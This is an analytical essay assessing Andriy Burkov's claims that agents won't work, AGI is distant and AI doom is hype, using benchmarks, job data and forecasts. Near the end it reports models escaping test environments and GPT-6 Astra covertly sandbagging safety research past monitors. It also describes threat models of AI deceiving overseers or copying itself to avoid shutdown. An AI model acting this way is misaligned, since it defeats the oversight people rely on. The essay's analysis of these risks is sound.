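METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can do. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour when Burkov gave his interview. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) estimated horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new and harder tasks, mostly in software. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

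A 50% success rate would be too low for an employee. If failures are spread evenly through a task, as the formula above assumes, a model with a 27-hour horizon reaches 95% success only on tasks of up to about two hours, and 99% on tasks of up to about 23 minutes. Burkov wants 95 or 99% accuracy from a single component before he relies on it in production. By that standard, the agents of late 2026 were useful for short jobs, and for long jobs if someone checked the work.

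The 27-hour figure also applies only to tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

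The Remote Labor Index comes closer to Burkov's question about doing people's work. It tests agents on real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, which seemed to fully support Burkov's view. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. The agent's work still fell short on most projects, but few people who saw the 2.5% result probably expected so large an improvement within 13 months.

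Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models regular tasks done by staff at the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, scored Fable 5.2 at about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra at 65%. None of the six models in that round met the standard for an employee on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

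These failures aren't much like the tractor part. The web is full of research reports, so a shortage of examples is an unlikely explanation. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans. The calculation that raised 9% to 71% assumed that a check would catch every failure, and models with this bias can't provide that check themselves.

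### Jobs

Burkov told Pondering AI that executives' predictions that AI will replace this or that profession within a few years have "no grounds at all". Yet his own company, in its description of his 2025 book, tells buyers that LLMs are quickly reshaping white-collar jobs and that understanding them is crucial for staying relevant in "an increasingly automated workforce".

That is sales copy, and both statements can be true because a job can change a great deal without disappearing. But Burkov's experience is less reassuring to workers than his remarks about executives. His team of four used LLMs to prototype a system that would otherwise have needed perhaps 15 separately trained models and, by his account, years of work. Previously, a team that wanted to go faster added people. If experts gain the most from LLMs, a company may hire fewer beginners even though no agent can do a whole job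 alone.

American employment figures are consistent with this but don't prove it. Axios reported in November 2026 on a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

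A comparison with an old trend can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of higher interest rates or a correction after the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022. Agents can't explain the start of the decline either, because hardly any company had a working agent in April 2023.

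## The claim that AGI is not in sight and that AI doom is hype

In his two long interviews of 2025, Burkov didn't discuss whether AI might cause human extinction. He didn't mention Geoffrey Hinton or Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the best-known people who warn of it, or the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI labs to pause their largest experiments. Two months after that letter, according to Brookings, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

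Burkov's recorded arguments are mainly against claims about AGI and the people who profit from them, and any dismissal of AI doom has to rest on those arguments. The closest recorded statement about doom itself is a second-hand account from the podcast host who summarised his views on magic and consciousness. According to the host, Burkov also complains that unethical people make baseless claims that scare the public and push gullible people into terrible decisions.

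The case against AGI claims was respectable in March 2025 but has weakened considerably since. Even if all of it were true, it wouldn't show that AI is safe.

### The monkey and the stick

Krohn asked when AGI might arrive, and Burkov replied that "we may have it in the future" means about as much as "we may have teleportation in the future". He didn't call AGI impossible, since humans have something their ancestors lacked, so it has arisen naturally at least once.

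He thinks humans gained the ability to plan over an "infinite horizon". Crows drop nuts in front of cars so the wheels will crack them, but most animals use a tool only in the moment. A monkey that needs a stick to reach a banana will sleep on the stick, because it expects to want a banana tomorrow. If no bananas appear for more than three or four days, it throws the stick away, whereas a person would keep it just in case. People even use less plastic for the sake of generations they will never meet.

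Burkov told the Super Data Science Podcast that LLMs have nothing like this. He called them "reactive" because they answer when someone asks, and any goal they have comes from whoever wrote the prompt. They also lack a sense of their own ignorance. A person who knows only that planets go round stars will send you to an astronomer, but a model will answer anyway. Burkov said a model that could reliably observe and criticise itself would be a step towards AGI, as would an explanation of how humans plan. As far as he knew, nobody had a clear idea how to get there.

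To get from these remarks to "AI doom is hype", the argument has to run roughly like this:

1. LLMs only react. They can't plan far ahead, have no goals of their own and can't judge what they know.
2. A system with those limits isn't AGI.
3. Nobody knows how to remove the limits, so AGI isn't in sight.
4. Only AGI could endanger humanity.
5. Therefore no danger to humanity is in sight.

Burkov has said the first three more or less outright. He hasn't said the fourth, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

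### Do LLMs only react?

The monkey story is charming, though Burkov gave no source for it, and it describes a scale better than it describes a gap. In repeated games, the subject of his doctorate, theorists usually put such a scale into a single number, the discount factor γ. A reward worth b that arrives in n days counts today as

γⁿ × b

With γ = 0.5, a banana five days away is worth about 3% of a banana now, so the stick isn't worth keeping. With γ = 0.99, it is worth about 95%. Both players have an infinite horizon in the technical sense and differ only in γ. Real brains may not work like this, but the example shows that far-sightedness needn't be a separate faculty that only humans have.

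Caring about next week is easier than planning for it, and in 2025 the models were bad at planning. Karpathy, whom Burkov praises for choosing his words cautiously, still counted long-horizon planning among their gaps that October, according to Fortune (2025). Since then, the software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate have grown from about an hour to up to 27 hours. Task length doesn't measure how far ahead a model plans, because an agent can finish a long job by taking one sensible step after another. But a day's programming requires some early work that becomes useful only much later.

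Being "reactive" also limits an LLM less than it sounds. An LLM does nothing until a program calls it, but a short loop can call it again after every action and give it the result along with its saved notes. The series of calls can then pursue one aim for days, even though each call is a reaction. That aim comes from outside the LLM, but human aims also came from outside, since by Burkov's own account evolution made people into planners.

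His point about self-knowledge has held up better. Models have some internal signal of what they don't know, and they often answer regardless.

### Is AGI out of sight?

Comparing AGI to teleportation is unfair because eight billion people already have general intelligence, while no animal can teleport. Burkov's own story about evolution is a reason to think that other general intelligences are possible.

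Burkov may still be right that nobody has a clear idea how to build AGI. That matters less for neural networks than it would for a bridge, because their developers often get abilities they didn't design. For example, nobody at Anthropic wrote code to make a model choose its rhyme before starting a line of poetry. Krohn suggested that AGI might need separate modules, including something like a prefrontal cortex, instead of one ever larger transformer, and Burkov broadly agreed. But the labs are now counting on AI to do much of the research. In June 2026, Daily Sabah reported that Anthropic considered it plausible but uncertain that AI systems would come to design and train their successors with little human help. OpenAI predicted that this would happen by March 2028.

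Burkov has given no date for AGI, unlike lab leaders, who have given many. In early 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view", and Anthropic's Dario Amodei said it could arrive as early as 2026. Fortune (2025) found that many researchers considered such claims marketing spin. 2026 does look too early, since agents still fail on most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

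The later forecasts are only slightly more cautious. In October 2026, the Free Press Journal reported that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expected AGI within two to three years. In November, Digg reported that his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%.

Burkov disagrees with Hassabis and Legg partly because they define AGI differently. Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a demanding test, he has proposed training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it derives general relativity. Burkov means a machine that plans without limit, has its own goals and deserves the trust people give one another. A system could do nearly all human intellectual work and still not meet the last two requirements, so Burkov could be right that AGI as he defines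 it is far off, even if AGI as Legg defines it arrives when Legg predicts.

Both DeepMind founders have an obvious interest in sounding confident, but the track record of the founders and people like them is a better guide than their motives. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, missed by the most, along with the general public. They had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they reached $100 billion by July. AI experts did better but also underestimated the pace of progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Even Todd, who is more bullish than most, had predicted a score of only 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very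 hard mathematics, by the end of the year. Models reached 94% by September.

We can't tell from eighteen months of benchmark scores and revenue when AGI will arrive. Someone who is slightly too optimistic about next year may be far too optimistic about the year after. The claims that annoyed Burkov most were also about professions disappearing, which is harder to forecast than revenue. Still, he told Pondering AI that executives simply made their numbers up, which seems unlikely given how accurate those numbers turned out to be.

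### Does danger need AGI?

The weakest step in Burkov's argument is the inference that without AGI there is no danger, and he gives a counterexample himself. When Krohn asked how anyone could build robust systems out of several agents, Burkov replied that people who want agents to do their jobs while they sleep, without worrying that the agents will enter nuclear codes, will need something like an AGI that they can trust as they trust a regular human being. Until then, he said, building such systems is "a recipe for disaster".

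So he thinks today's models are dangerous in a critical system because they are not AGI. The missiles may have been a figure of speech, but the same reasoning applies to a power grid.

People who fear extinction, by contrast, expect a more capable system to be more dangerous unless someone has managed to give it human values, which they call alignment. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the blogger Sean Goedecke lists the ways they think extinction could happen. He ranks an engineered plague as the most plausible, followed by a nuclear war started by AI in military systems. An AI might kill people deliberately, to stop them interfering with its plans, or incidentally, as builders pave over an anthill to make a road.

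The builders were hired to make the road and didn't come up with that goal themselves. A capable system can likewise cause this kind of harm in pursuing an assigned goal, if nobody has ruled that harm out.

Models already do things nobody assigned. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in September that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken out of their test environments without permission. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, so it is weak evidence of hostility toward humanity. But it does count against the reassuring idea that LLMs only do what their prompts tell them.

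Misuse doesn't need AGI either, because a human supplies the goals and the long-term plan. CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. These attacks do real harm with systems well short of AGI, but that harm is far less severe than extinction.

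Burkov has a better defence available in his own arithmetic. A plot to kill everyone would have many steps, and if each has an 85% chance of success, 15 in a row all succeed only 9% of the time. An unreliable machine makes a poor conspirator. How much protection this gives depends on how often the machine can try. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability q, the chance that at least one of N succeeds is

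1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

With q = 0.09 and 30 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 94%. Hacking allows repeated attempts because a failure has almost no consequences. A failed attempt to release a plague would probably put every government on alert, so there might never be a second. Developers are also working to make models more reliable, which would weaken the protection that the models' errors provide.

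Another common reply is that someone would just turn the machine off. Goedecke doesn't find this plausible, since an AI able to design a plague could pretend to be curing cancer, or copy itself to a data centre where nobody would interfere. Goedecke is assuming a far more capable system than any LLM of 2025. Burkov's description of the models was a decent reason not to expect extinction that year, but it is weak evidence about their successors.

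### Who profits

Burkov also questioned executives' motives. He said that the head of a big company represents the shareholders and so will make any legal statement that raises the share price. Jensen Huang's talk of a year of agents was good for Nvidia because agents run on the chips Nvidia sells. Salesforce, which sells business software online, once declared traditional software dead and had a logo with the word "software" crossed out. Traditional software is still around, and Salesforce has moved on to agents.

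Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, makes the same argument. "Don't listen to CEOs," he told Axios, as quoted by Capacity, because they have a vested interest in the power of their products. He added that AI researchers have a long history of expecting human-level machines too soon. Burkov told Pondering AI he was surprised that he could think of hardly any scientists who objected in public except LeCun and the critic Gary Marcus.

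This works well against boasts, but it is harder to apply to a company that warns its product might kill everyone. Critics quoted by Daily Sabah have tried, calling the labs' warnings "fear-mongering" or a calculated pitch to investors, presumably reasoning that a terrifying product must be a powerful one.

A different version is regulatory capture, in which an industry gets the government to write rules that favour the firms already in it. Burkov doesn't make this charge in either interview, but David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, does. In November 2026, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies use a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in December that Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". He has a point about the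 assessments and the testing, since a start-up can afford them less easily than Anthropic can. But the waiting period would mainly slow the leading companies, including Anthropic.

If financial motives determined what the labs say, two companies with similar products should say similar things. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) described the two companies' leaders contradicting each other on whether AI would devastate white-collar work or boost it. They might only be courting different customers, but then the motive argument can explain any statement, so it doesn't help us tell which ones are true.

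Employees' concerns are harder to dismiss as hype, because a slowdown could cost many of them money. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of several AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic because he thought that neither it nor its competitors were acting responsibly (Huamani, 2026).

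Coxon also wrote in the post that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Many readers took this for a publicity stunt, and Goedecke wrote his essay in reply. He points out that Yudkowsky has been publishing papers on the subject since at least 2008, when no company had a chatbot to sell, and that researchers have been sharing estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of catastrophe, since about 2010.

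Goedecke says many such people work at AI labs because they think somebody will build superintelligence regardless, that the first to do so may be able to stop everyone else, and that a well-aligned superintelligence could save humanity. They would rather careful people built it first. This belief is convenient for someone with a well-paid job at a lab, but that doesn't make it insincere.

Goedecke is conflicted about AI risk and finds extinction too silly to believe, which makes him a more useful witness to the sincerity of those who do believe in it. But sincere people can still be wrong. The motive argument is a reason to check what executives say, and Burkov sometimes uses it in place of checking.

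### Grandmother's language model

Burkov's enthusiasm for open models makes it harder to call him simply a pessimist. He estimated that DeepSeek cut the cost of training a leading model from $20 to $50 million down to $5 to $10 million. DeepSeek charged about $2 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged about $60. He said that because DeepSeek also published the recipe, it had given state-of-the-art AI to anyone, "to your brother, to your grandmother", and removed any competitive advantage the biggest companies had.

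The last part was wrong, at least commercially. The $100 billion in revenue that Todd counted came a year and a half after R1.

Burkov refuses to call open-weight models open source, unlike LeCun, who uses the term for Meta's Llama models. A few developers also release their training data, but Burkov estimated that the public datasets hold four or five trillion tokens, about a quarter of what a competitive model needed in 2025. He suspects that companies keep their data secret partly because it contains pirated books.

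He didn't discuss what else people might do with a state-of-the-art model at home. The British agency found attackers using cheap open models, among other tools. Nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so "turn it off" isn't an option, and a waiting period for the leading labs wouldn't affect it. But it would also be dangerous for a few companies alone to control the strongest AI, and open models are one of the few checks on them. If DeepSeek's recipe threatens the labs' profits, the labs have a motive to exaggerate the danger of open models, which is the best argument for taking Sacks's suspicion seriously.

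### Replies to Burkov

Much of the criticism of LLM sceptics, including the posts by Sanfilippo and Goedecke, isn't about Burkov. The replies that do address him are mostly friendly.

Kimberly Nevala, who hosts Pondering AI, told Burkov that she appreciates his work because he criticises only the "rampant hype" and misrepresentation around the technology, not the technology itself. He does build products with LLMs and ranks them with the personal computer, but he sometimes criticises the technology too. "Agents will never work in real life" is a prediction about what the technology can do, and it was wrong regardless of what executives said about agents.

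Krohn was surprised by that prediction and checked that Burkov wasn't talking about aeroplanes. After hearing the reasons, he called them "a compelling argument", though podcast hosts are usually polite to their guests. He didn't press Burkov on the teleportation comparison either.

The most direct criticism came from the blog Thought Eddies (2024), in a reply to Burkov's post of August 2024. The blogger had learned most skills by watching how more skilled people solve problems, and so wasn't sure that pattern matching and reasoning are different things. But the blogger also doubted that a model could have come up with one of the blogger's own programs from a general description, and suspected that a description detailed enough to work would already contain most of the design. Burkov later said much the same about software for molecules that nobody else has studied.
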